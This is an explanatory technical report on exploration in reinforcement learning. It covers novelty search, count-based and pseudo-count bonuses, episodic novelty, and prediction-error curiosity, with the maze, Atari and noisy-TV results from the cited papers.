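# Curiosity and novelty bonuses as a gradient-based substitute for novelty search

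## Deceptive rewards and the idea of searching for novelty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It works badly when the reward is zero nearly everywhere or when following it leads to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed a remedy called novelty search. It comes from the neighbouring field of evolutionary computation, where a program keeps a population of candidate solutions and copies the better ones with random changes. Novelty search keeps candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones, without using the goal as a guide.

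Curiosity and novelty bonuses bring part of that idea into reinforcement learning. The designer gives the agent a small extra reward for reaching anything unfamiliar and keeps the usual training method, which adjusts a neural network in small steps to increase reward. These bonuses are much easier to fit into modern systems than an evolving population. It is less clear whether they can do what novelty search does, and the answer depends on how ordinary rewards fail.

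### Rewards, returns and policies

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the part that learns and chooses, and its environment is everything it cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent receives a state (for a robot in a maze, its sensor readings) and picks an action, such as turning or driving forward. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one complete run, such as a game or a trip through the maze, after which the environment resets.

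The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now contributes 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to finish quickly. Without it, a robot that earns 1 for leaving a maze gets the same return whether it leaves after ten steps or ten thousand.

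The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s, and in the systems discussed here a neural network with adjustable weights θ computes this probability. The value function of a policy gives the return the agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows that policy. Value therefore depends on what the agent does next, and this dependence causes most of the problems described below. For example, a side corridor that leads to the exit has high value for a robot that will follow it to the end, and almost none for a robot that always turns back halfway.

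Policy-gradient methods improve the policy directly, by moving the weights in whatever direction raises the expected return J(θ). There seems to be an obstacle. A change in the weights alters which actions the agent takes, and so also which states it ends up in, and the agent usually has no formula for how its environment works. A result known as the policy gradient theorem removes the difficulty, because the unknown effect on the states drops out of the expression. What remains is something the agent can estimate from its own episodes:

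∇J(θ) ∝ E[ Gₜ ∇ ln π(Aₜ|Sₜ, θ) ]

∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights, E is the average over episodes played with the current policy, and Aₜ and Sₜ are the action and state at step t. The term ∇ ln π(Aₜ|Sₜ, θ) is the direction in weight space that makes action Aₜ more likely in state Sₜ. The update moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the return Gₜ, or in the opposite direction if the return is negative. In practice one subtracts a baseline from the return, often an estimate of the state's value, so that an action becomes more likely only when it did better than expected. This reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average.

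This formula requires differentiating only the policy network, whose inner workings the designer knows completely. The return enters as a plain number, which can come from a smooth function, a video game's score counter, or a program that nobody could differentiate. A designer can therefore add nearly anything to the reward and train on the sum, and every novelty bonus relies on this.

### Sparse rewards, deceptive rewards and stepping stones

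Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching the exit of a maze and 0 for everything else. If an untrained policy wanders the maze without ever reaching the exit, every Gₜ is zero, so every update in the formula above is zero and the policy doesn't change. A reward that is zero almost everywhere is called a sparse reward.

A deceptive reward gives the robot a direction to follow, but the wrong one. If the robot is rewarded for its straight-line closeness to the exit, and the maze has a cul-de-sac that stops just short of the exit, its reward rises steadily as it drives into the cul-de-sac. Any route that reaches the exit starts by driving away from it, which lowers the reward at first. In theory, policy gradient methods with small enough steps converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, and staying at the end of the cul-de-sac can be one.

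In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Conti, Madhavan and colleagues gave a reason why this hurts more in reinforcement learning than in image classification. A classifier learns from a data set that someone else collected. A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, so a policy that has settled on the cul-de-sac mostly gathers more experience of the cul-de-sac. The usual safeguard is to let the agent act at random some of the time, which Conti and colleagues call undirected exploration, or dithering. They note that most of the successes of deep reinforcement learning up to then had come despite its use. A few random moves will get a robot out of a corner but will rarely carry it through a long detour.

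In both cases, the robot gets no reward for the stepping stones, the intermediate states or behaviours it must pass through to reach the goal. These may not look like progress. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger pushed into either end. The obvious move is to pull the fingers apart, but this doesn't free them. Escaping requires pushing them together, which looks like getting more stuck. Scoring attempts by how far apart the fingers are would therefore penalise the step needed to escape.

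In the book chapter *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, from the same year, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that this is normal for ambitious goals, because the steps that lead to something need not resemble it. Flatworms are among our ancestors, for example, but selecting for resemblance to humans would have eliminated them. The chapter's most concrete evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like and letting the software vary them. Visitors ended up with recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, but the near ancestors of these pictures mostly looked like something else, and visitors who set out to breed a particular object were often frustrated. When Woolley and Stanley later made some of the finished pictures explicit targets for the same algorithm, it could not effectively find them again.

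I would not rely too heavily on Picbreeder, because its collection contains the pictures that happened to turn out well. It supports the claim that stepping stones can look unlike the goal, but not that browsing without a goal will reach any particular picture somebody wants.

Lehman and Stanley also use "deceptive" more broadly than this report does. They call a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve it in reasonable time, so one finds out whether a problem is deceptive by trying to solve it. Here, a reward is deceptive when improving it locally leads away from the best solution.

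Designers have long worked around deceptive rewards by manually splitting a hard task into stages of increasing difficulty, each with its own reward. This works if the designer already knows the stepping stones, but for an ambitious goal they usually don't.

### How novelty search works

Because the stepping stones are unknown, novelty search uses difference from past behaviors as a proxy for them. It needs an evolutionary algorithm, and Lehman and Stanley used NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with very small neural networks and adds nodes and connections as they evolve.

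The designer first chooses a behaviour characterisation, a short list of numbers that describes what a candidate did. For a maze robot, Lehman and Stanley used its position when time ran out. Two robots with quite different networks therefore count as behaving the same way if they end up in the same corner.

The algorithm then runs each new candidate and compares its behaviour with two groups, the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared. The novelty score ρ of a candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours in those groups:

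ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. With k = 3 the arithmetic is easy to follow. A robot that stops in a crowded corner, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours, scores 2. One that stops in an empty corridor, at distances 40, 50 and 60, scores 50. Once a few dozen of its descendants have stopped in that corridor too, stopping there scores next to nothing, and the advantage passes to whichever robot gets out of the far end.

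A candidate whose score exceeds a threshold enters the archive permanently. In the 2008 version, the threshold fell by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without an addition and rose by 20% if more than four candidates were added in the same span. The archive keeps the population from returning to places it has already been.

Finally, the candidates with the highest novelty scores reproduce. Distance to the goal does not affect selection. The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only so that it can stop the search.

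Lehman and Stanley answer the worry that there are endlessly many ways to be different by arguing that the task itself limits them. Countless networks end at the same spot in a maze, and walls and physics rule out most imaginable behaviours. NEAT also starts with small networks, so simple behaviours appear before complicated ones. When the task is to make a two-legged robot walk, the early candidates all fall over, and novelty search favours those that fall in a new way. Once the simple ways of falling run out, a robot has to stay up for a while to do something new.

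### The maze and biped experiments

The main test in *Abandoning Objectives* reused the two mazes of the 2008 paper. A simulated robot with six distance sensors and a four-part compass towards the goal had a fixed time to reach it. Both mazes had dead ends leading towards the goal, and in the hard maze the robot had to pass through regions much farther from the goal to reach it. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with identical settings but scored the robots in three ways: by the novelty of their final position, by its closeness to the goal, and at random. Each run had a population of 250 and a limit of 250,000 evaluations, each being one robot's attempt at the maze.

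| Selection by | Medium maze, runs solved (mean evaluations) | Hard maze, runs solved (mean evaluations) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 (18,274) | 39 of 40 (35,109, successful runs only) |
| Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 (56,334) | 3 of 40 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal did no better than selecting at random. Random selection also shows roughly how a sparse reward would have done, since a score of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere rates all robots equally until one reaches the goal by luck. The number of evaluations varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for novelty search in the hard maze was 30,236), but the difference between novelty search's 39 successes and the 3 from selecting for closeness does not depend on the average number of evaluations.

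The goal of a maze is a position, so a designer who describes behaviour by the robot's final position has already supplied some knowledge of the task. Lehman and Stanley tested how much the success of novelty search depended on this choice by trying other descriptions. Recording the robot's position 200 times along its path, which gives a description of 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search. Dividing the maze into a four-by-four grid, so that only 16 behaviours counted as distinct, slowed it about threefold, to 117,107 evaluations. Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal was much more harmful than using the coarse grid, and the search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. That description treats robots at opposite ends of the maze as the same if they are equally far from the exit, so a robot in a dead end can make a useful intermediate position elsewhere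 look already explored.

The success of novelty search also depends on the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls of the hard maze, robots could wander off into open space, where each slightly different heading ended somewhere new. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and selection by closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100, a difference that was not significant. The route to the goal was no harder than before, but novelty search mostly failed because robots could find new places more easily outside the maze.

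The second test was a simulated three-dimensional biped with six degrees of freedom and only two inputs, a contact sensor on each foot. It had 15 simulated seconds to travel as far as possible. One version of the search selected for squared distance travelled. The novelty version compared the position of the robot's centre of mass, sampled once a second, so two gaits that ended at the same place could still count as different. Over 50 runs of each, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for distance selection. The best walkers covered 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the distance runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps, presumably making a long lunge or a controlled fall.

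This result is weaker than the maze result. The averages are closer, the novelty runs varied widely, and the novelty score used timing information that the distance score lacked. Lehman and Stanley defend the comparison by arguing that adding timing to the distance score would have favoured one style of walking. That is reasonable, but it remains unclear how much of the gain came from ignoring the goal and how much from the timing information.

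The book chapter adds to the small sample of two hand-made mazes and a biped. In it, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes and evolved small programs, instead of neural networks, to steer through them, with ten runs per maze for each selection rule. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than selection by closeness to the goal or selection at random. All three methods did worse as the mazes got harder, and none reliably solved many mazes whose shortest path was longer than 80 squares. Lehman and Stanley take this as tentative support for the view that some specific goals may be unreachable from a random start, whatever one selects for.

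*Abandoning Objectives* says that novelty search "is not a panacea" and that it would be a mistake to conclude that it is better than searching for an objective. Because novelty search ignores the goal, it has no pressure to refine a solution once it has found one, so the paper suggests tuning its best finds with an ordinary objective-driven search. It also predicts that novelty search will struggle where the space of behaviours is too large or where it is unclear what counts as a behaviour, and gives pattern classification as an example.

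### From a population to a single policy

Most reinforcement learning today trains one policy, or a few, by gradients. Such a policy has no population to spread across a maze, and its designer may have no short description of its behaviour to compare. What it does have is a reward, and the policy gradient accepts any number as reward. The designer can therefore add an intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own experience, to the extrinsic reward that comes from the task:

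total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

where β sets how much the bonus counts. If the intrinsic part is large in unfamiliar states, the agent receives a non-zero return for going somewhere new even when the task pays nothing, and the updates that were zero under a sparse reward no longer are.

Lehman and Stanley noted that novelty search is related to work on curiosity in reinforcement learning. Conti and colleagues pointed out that the reward bonuses in use by 2018 scored each state separately, whereas novelty search scores an agent's behavior as a whole. They combined novelty search with an evolutionary method and left combining it with policy gradients to future work. It remains open whether a reward bonus can supply the missing stepping stones when a single policy learns by gradients, or whether that depends on novelty search's population, archive and freedom to ignore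 the goal.

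## Bonuses that count visits

The simplest intrinsic reward comes from counting. The program records how often the agent has been in each state and adds to the task reward

β / √n(s)

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the present one. The first visit earns β, the fourth β/2 and the hundredth β/10. A robot in a maze therefore earns ten times as much for entering a new corridor as for its hundredth trip down an old one, and the new corridor loses its advantage as the robot keeps using it. Novelty scores fall in much the same way.

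### Optimism toward the unknown

The bonus uses a square root because the likely error in an average reward estimated from n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Adding β/√n to the estimate gives a value near the top of the plausible range for the true average. An agent that always picks the action with the highest such value follows the principle of optimism under uncertainty, treating an unfamiliar option as about as good as it might be.

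Suppose an agent has pulled lever A 100 times for an average reward of 0.5, and lever B 4 times for an average of 0.3. With β = 1, A scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and B scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the agent pulls B. If B keeps averaging 0.3, its score drops below 0.6 after its twelfth pull and the agent goes back to A. The extra pulls let the agent find out whether B's first four were unlucky.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended this from levers to problems where actions also change the agent's state. Their algorithm, MBIE-EB, keeps a count n(s,a) for every pair of state and action, together with the average reward R̂(s,a) and the fraction of times T̂(s′|s,a) that the action led to each next state s′. From these it computes an optimistic estimate Q̃ of the return from each action:

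Q̃(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q̃(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The agent takes the action with the highest Q̃. Pairs it has never tried start at 1/(1−γ), the largest return possible when no reward exceeds 1. The equation passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it, so an untried lever at the far end of a corridor raises the value of the corridor's entrance, and the agent goes there on purpose.

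Strehl and Littman proved a guarantee for this algorithm. Take any ε and δ between 0 and 1, let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions, let m be the number of samples of each pair that the algorithm uses before it ignores further ones, and write H for 1/(1−γ). Then, for a suitable m and for β = H √(ln(2|S||A|m/δ)/2), with probability at least 1−δ the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible expected return from its current state at all but

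O( (H⁶|S||A|/ε³) × ln(H/ε) × ln(1/δ) × (|S| + ln(H|S||A|/(εδ))) )

time steps, where O(…) means at most a constant times the expression inside.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and fixed transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent must also observe its state exactly and recompute Q̃ whenever its model changes. With this β, Q̃ very probably never falls below the true optimal value. So if the agent's plan keeps to state-action pairs it has sampled often, where its model is accurate, the plan is nearly optimal. Otherwise the plan has a fair chance of reaching a pair it has sampled too little, which can happen only a limited number of times before the agent has sampled every pair enough.

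The bound for MBIE-EB is far too loose to predict training time, since with γ = 0.99 the factor H⁶ alone is a trillion. It is useful because it grows only polynomially with the number of states, while random exploration can take exponentially many attempts. In a corridor of 30 steps with two choices at each step, where any wrong choice sends the agent back to the start, an agent choosing at random needs about a billion attempts to get through, and each further step doubles that number.

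How fast the bonus shrinks also matters. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus stays below β/n can offer this kind of guarantee. After 100 visits, a 1/n bonus has fallen to a hundredth of its first value, compared with a tenth for a 1/√n bonus, so an agent using the 1/n bonus can give up on a good option after a run of bad luck.

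Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, applies the same formula without meeting the theorem's conditions. The main difference, as Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) point out in *#Exploration*, is that MBIE-EB recomputes its values before each action, so a bonus in one state immediately affects what it does in the others. A deep network learns about a bonus only from episodes in which the agent collected it. The agent therefore still has to find a new state through random actions, and the bonus then makes it return and continue from there. The theorem also needs a β above 100 when γ = 0.99, while Tang and colleagues used 0.01.

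### Pseudo-counts for images

Counting exact states fails when the state is an image. In the Atari game *Freeway*, the player walks a chicken across a busy road. The cars are in different positions each time the chicken reaches the far side, so the screen is different too. Nearly every screen would have a count of one, and the thousandth crossing would earn the same bonus as the first.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the table with a density model, a program that learns from the images so far how probable each possible image is. Their idea was to work out the count from how much the model changes when it sees an image again. Let p be the probability the model gives an image before seeing it once more, and p′ the probability it gives the same image just afterwards. If the model behaved like a table with N sightings of this image among T images in all, then

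p = N/T and p′ = (N+1)/(T+1).

The first equation gives T = N/p. Putting this into the second gives p′(N/p + 1) = N + 1, and collecting the terms in N gives N(p′ − p)/p = 1 − p′. Hence

N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p).

Bellemare and colleagues call N the pseudo-count. For an image that has appeared 2 times in 10, p = 0.2 and p′ = 3/11. The numerator is 0.2 × 8/11 = 1.6/11 and the denominator is 3/11 − 2.2/11 = 0.8/11, so N = 2, which matches the actual count.

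Unlike a table, a density model can also give sensible pseudo-counts for images it has never seen. Suppose a new picture resembles many earlier ones, and the model gives it probability 0.05 before seeing it and 0.06 after. Its pseudo-count is 0.05 × 0.94 / 0.01 = 4.7, so the agent receives roughly the bonus for a fifth visit. If the picture resembled nothing so far, its probability would start close to zero and rise by a large factor, giving a pseudo-count near zero and a large bonus.

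The formula works only if learning from an image never lowers the probability the model assigns to it, a property that Bellemare and colleagues call learning-positive. Otherwise, the count comes out negative. The model must also not adjust too much after each image. If it does, its pseudo-counts become a vanishing fraction of the real counts, even if its probabilities converge to the correct ones.

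*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* tests pseudo-counts on *Freeway* with a simple density model that predicts each pixel from other pixels. The chicken stood still for 250,000 frames, walked up for 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in line with the real count, even though the cars were never in the same places. By the end the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers and in a different ratio, but they were still higher for the starting position than for the top, and an exploration bonus mainly needs that order to be right.

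The harder test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must cross rooms full of traps and rarely scores. Most earlier agents scored close to zero on average. Bellemare and colleagues added a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01) to Q-learning, a method that estimates the return of each action and trains on a store of past experience. Within 50 million frames, their agent consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. They also changed how the learner computed its targets, which helped with and without the bonus.

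The choice of learner made a large difference. Bellemare and colleagues added the same bonus to A3C, which trains its policy by policy gradients and does not store old experience. The bonus reduced the number of games in which A3C failed to do clearly better than random play from 15 to 10, out of 60. But in *Montezuma's Revenge*, A3C with the bonus scored 142 points, against 3,439 for Q-learning with it, according to the comparison table of Tang and colleagues. They attribute the gap to Q-learning's store of experience, because a learner that can train many times on one rare success needs fewer of them. This limits the bonus as a guide for policy gradients, since the agent can reach a stepping stone too few times to learn the way there.

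Bellemare and colleagues also suggest that the density model may learn much faster than the policy. If so, the bonus for a place can fade before the policy learns to reach it reliably.

The same paper connects counting with older research on curiosity, which rewards an agent for what it learns. One measure of learning is information gain, which is how much an observation changes a model's beliefs. For a wide class of density models, Bellemare and colleagues proved that information gain is at most 1/N, where N is the pseudo-count. Together with Kolter and Ng's result, this means that in small finite problems a bonus proportional to immediate information gain shrinks too fast for the guarantee above to hold.

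### Hashing and coin flips

Tang and colleagues made similar images share a count without using a density model. They kept the table but counted short codes instead of individual states. A function φ turns each state into a code, and the bonus becomes β/√n(φ(s)). Their basic choice, SimHash, multiplies the state (as a list of numbers) by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the k results. Each sign shows which side of a random plane the state is on, so states that point in similar directions tend to get the same code. A larger k separates states more finely.

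Tang and colleagues trained with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. On four simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, such as getting a car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth, TRPO with random noise in its actions never found the reward, while TRPO with SimHash bonuses found it in all four. On Atari games they compared three kinds of code: SimHash applied to the raw pixels, the average colour in each cell of a coarse grid over the screen, and a code from a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The table gives average scores after 50 million steps.

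| TRPO with | *Frostbite* | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Solaris* | *Venture* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,869 | 0 | 2,758 | 121 |
| Codes from raw pixels | 4,683 | 0 | 2,897 | 263 |
| Codes from a colour grid | 3,150 | 238 | 1,201 | 616 |
| Learned codes | 5,214 | 75 | 4,467 | 445 |

No code is best everywhere, and in *Solaris* the agent scores less than half as much with the colour grid as it does without any bonus. The code does the same job as the behaviour characterisation in novelty search, and its coarseness matters for the same reason. A code that is too coarse makes useful new states look old, while one that is too fine makes every state look new. If the code records irrelevant details, the bonus rewards the agent for changing them.

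*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) tried to improve the counts by replacing the simple pixel predictor with PixelCNN, a strong image model. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) noted in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the density model must output proper probabilities, be learning-positive, and update exactly once per visit, which rules out the usual practice of training on batches. They proposed the Coin Flip Network, a counter without these restrictions.

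If you flip a fair coin n times and score each flip +1 or −1, the square of the average score, z², has an expected value of exactly 1/n. With one flip, z² is always 1. With two flips, the four equally likely outcomes give z² = 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/2. So if the program flipped a new coin at every visit to a state, the squared average of that state's flips would estimate 1/n, where n is the number of visits, without the program keeping a count. One coin gives a very noisy estimate, so the program flips d coins at each visit and averages the d estimates.

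A neural network can learn the average flips for each state, so the program does not need to store the flips themselves. Lobel and colleagues train the network to predict the d flips from the state. Because the flips are random, the prediction with the smallest squared error for a state visited n times is the average of its n sets of flips. The average squared output is therefore about 1/n, and its square root is the bonus 1/√n. An untrained network may output something near zero for an unfamiliar state, which would imply a very high count. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that an unfamiliar state starts with a count of about 1.

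One test of the Coin Flip Network used a 42-by-42 grid world that the agent sees as images, where the true visit counts are known. After 100,000 steps, the network's bonuses closely matched the true ones. PixelCNN gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times, although the bonus should be five times larger for states visited once. Random network distillation (RND), a popular bonus based on one network's error in copying another, followed the true bonuses with much more scatter.

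More accurate counts did not always produce better agents. In the standard versions of the grid world and *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Coin Flip Network did about as well as RND. It did better on 6 of 9 tasks with a simulated robot arm and tied on one. It also beat RND in the grid world and *Montezuma's Revenge* when Lobel and colleagues made the agent's actions less reliable. Unreliable actions change where the agent ends up. If the environment instead produces random images, each can look like a new state, and a count bonus can then draw the agent toward the noise, as it does in the alarm environment discussed below. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses the same counter to supply bonuses while a language model trains on human feedback.

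### Lifelong and episodic novelty

All these counts run over all of training, so they measure lifelong novelty. An episodic count resets to zero at the start of each episode, so the agent earns a bonus for states it has not yet visited in that episode, however often it visited them in earlier episodes.

Stanton and Clune (2018), in *Deep Curiosity Search*, argue that lifelong counts can exhaust the bonus for a stepping stone too early. For example, an agent may explore a hallway that ends in a locked door before it finds the key elsewhere. By then the hallway's bonus is gone, so nothing draws the agent back and it may never learn to open the door. Forgetting can cause a similar problem. In a maze where one branch requires swimming and another climbing, the agent may learn to swim, move on when the first branch stops giving a bonus, and forget how to swim while it learns to climb. Stanton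 and Clune group novelty search with lifelong counts because of its archive.

If the program's description of a state includes whether the agent holds the key, the hallway with the key is a new state and still earns a full bonus. Stanton and Clune assume that a neural network would treat the two states as the same, which is plausible because the hallway looks almost identical either way. Resetting the count avoids having to know in advance which details matter.

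Deep Curiosity Search tracks visits with a grid. It divides each room of a game into square tiles, mostly 16 pixels wide, and reads the agent's position from the game's memory. The agent gets a bonus of 1 for each tile it touches for the first time in the current game and 0 otherwise, and the whole grid resets when a new game starts. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the bonus counted three times as much as the game's own reward. The agent also receives the grid as an extra input, because the screen does not show which tiles it has already touched.

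Stanton and Clune trained Deep Curiosity Search with A2C, a policy-gradient method equivalent to A3C, for 160 million steps, with 25 runs per condition. Its median score in *Montezuma's Revenge* was 3,500, about the same as the best results with pseudo-counts, while A2C alone almost never scored. Its best agent reached 15 rooms, as did the pseudo-count agent. A policy-gradient learner can therefore get this far in the game without stored experience, although A3C with lifelong pseudo-counts had scored only 142 points. The comparison is imperfect because Deep Curiosity Search trained for about three times as many steps and read the agent's exact position from the game's memory, information the pseudo-count agents did not have.

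Without the bonus, but still with the grid as input, scores fell significantly in both *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Seaquest*, a submarine game with frequent rewards. Removing only the grid made no significant difference in *Seaquest*. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it kept some runs from leaving the first room, though at least a quarter of the runs still matched the full method. The bonus nearly doubled the median score in *Seaquest*, from 1,791 to 3,443, which was surprising because the game's single small screen leaves little to explore. Stanton and Clune suggest that learning to move everywhere may help the agent dodge and surface for air, but they did not test this.

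The method did poorly in several other games. In *Venture* it scored 12, against 1,356 for pseudo-counts from a neural density model, and in *Private Eye* it scored 1,105 against 15,806. A lifelong bonus fades as counts rise, so the agent eventually learns mainly from the task reward. An episodic bonus resets with each game, so it keeps rewarding the agent for visiting every dead end again. Stanton and Clune suggest reducing the episodic bonus's weight toward the end of training.

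Few studies compare the two kinds directly. In an earlier maze study, which Stanton and Clune summarise in the same paper, an episodic method did better overall than novelty search and was better at learning to open doors. Combining episodic and lifelong novelty worked better than episodic novelty alone. Those experiments used a simple maze and networks of about 100 weights, so they are weak evidence about large networks.

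*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) examined problems where the environment changes between episodes, such as a game that draws a new map each time. Lifelong bonuses, which the study calls global, worked in the examples where similar-looking states were worth about the same in every episode. They failed in the example where the value of such states varied a lot, while the episodic bonus succeeded. Lifelong bonuses can fail this way because their counts carry over from one map to the next. If a red door led nowhere on a hundred earlier maps, the agent gets little bonus for trying it on a map where it leads to the exit.

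This gives designers a rule, but it is hard to apply in advance because it depends on how much values vary between episodes and on the features the program uses to determine whether two states are alike. A designer usually knows neither when starting a new task with a sparse reward.

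## Bonuses for prediction error and the noisy-TV failure

A count bonus falls with every visit, whether or not the agent learned anything. Another family of bonuses is meant to measure how much is left to learn. The program trains a model to predict the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and gives the agent a larger bonus the more wrong the model was. The bonus is small in a familiar corridor, where the model predicts well, and large in a new one until the model has learned that corridor too. This is what reinforcement learning researchers usually mean by curiosity.

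Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 1991. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, restate his reward as

r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖

where f(s, a) is the model's prediction, s′ is the state that actually followed, and the bars stand for the distance between them.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

When the state is an image, this distance covers every pixel, and many pixels have nothing to do with the agent. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. It is very hard to predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps earning a bonus for watching a tree. Their solution, the intrinsic curiosity module, predicts a short description of the image instead of the image itself. It has three parts, all of them neural networks:

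- The encoder φ turns each observation into a list of 288 numbers.
- The inverse model takes the encodings of two successive states, φ(s) and φ(s′), and guesses which action led from one to the other.
- The forward model takes φ(s) and the action and predicts φ(s′).

The bonus is the forward model's squared error,

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the forward model's prediction and η sets the scale.

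The encoder, inverse model and forward model all train alongside the policy. The training objective weights the inverse model's error by 0.8 and the forward model's error by 0.2. If the encoder learned only to keep the forward model's error small, it could output the same numbers for every image, and the bonus would vanish everywhere. The inverse model prevents this because it can't guess the action from identical encodings.

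The inverse model also determines what the encoder keeps. When a robot turns left, the walls in its view slide to the right, so the inverse model can use the walls' positions to guess the action. The leaves flutter the same way whatever the robot does, so they don't help with the guess. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to represent them, and the forward model doesn't have to predict them.

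Pathak and colleagues also want the encoder to keep information about things that can affect the agent but that it cannot control, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. The training does not guarantee this, since the sight of an approaching car is little help in working out which way the agent has just turned. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) list this as a possible drawback of the method in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*.

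Pathak and colleagues tested the module with an A3C learner in the first-person game *Doom*, on a map of nine rooms where the only reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, A3C alone failed, while A3C with the module learned the task quickly. From 350 steps away, neither A3C alone nor a version of the module that predicted raw pixels ever succeeded. With the full module, the agent reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, though each method had only three runs. Agents that received random numbers as a bonus never reached the vest, so the bonus had to carry information about the environment.

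Another test filled 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with the module still reached a perfect score when it started 270 steps from the goal. The pixel version did much worse, although it had solved the same task without the noise.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on the bonus alone got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. It stopped 38% of the way through, at a pit that takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. An agent that always falls in never earns a bonus for reaching the other side. Like a count-based bonus, a prediction-error bonus rewards a stepping stone only after the agent has reached it by other means.

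Burda and colleagues then trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. Agents with the inverse-model encoder scored more than random play in 75% of the Atari games. Agents with a fixed random network as the encoder did so in 70%, so learning the encoder made little difference there. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. They saw no agents stuck on randomness in these games, so they built an environment to show the problem.

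### A coin that never stops paying

Suppose one state contains a fair coin, and the model has to predict 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Its best prediction is 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however long it trains. Another state contains a door that always opens onto the same room, which the model can learn to predict. The model's error there starts at 1 and halves at each visit. If the bonus equals the error, the door gives a larger bonus than the coin on the first two visits, the same bonus on the third, and a smaller one from the fourth visit on. Over 100 visits, the bonuses total just under 2 for the door and 25 for the coin.

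Discounting does not help much. With γ = 0.99, staying at the coin forever has an expected return of 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25. A door yields less than 2 in total, no matter how often the agent revisits it, so leaving the coin is worthwhile only if the agent can find at least 13 new doors soon. A large maze may have that many early in training, but once the agent has learned most of the maze, staying at the coin gives the higher return.

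A count bonus would handle the coin better, because heads and tails both become familiar after a few tosses. It would fail only on random outcomes that never repeat, whereas a prediction-error bonus fails on both kinds of randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the expected bonus for a transition equals the transition's entropy, a measure of how random it is, so an agent that maximises the bonus seeks out the most random transitions it can find. They add that the same thing can happen without real randomness if the model is too weak to learn a pattern or the agent cannot see what causes it.

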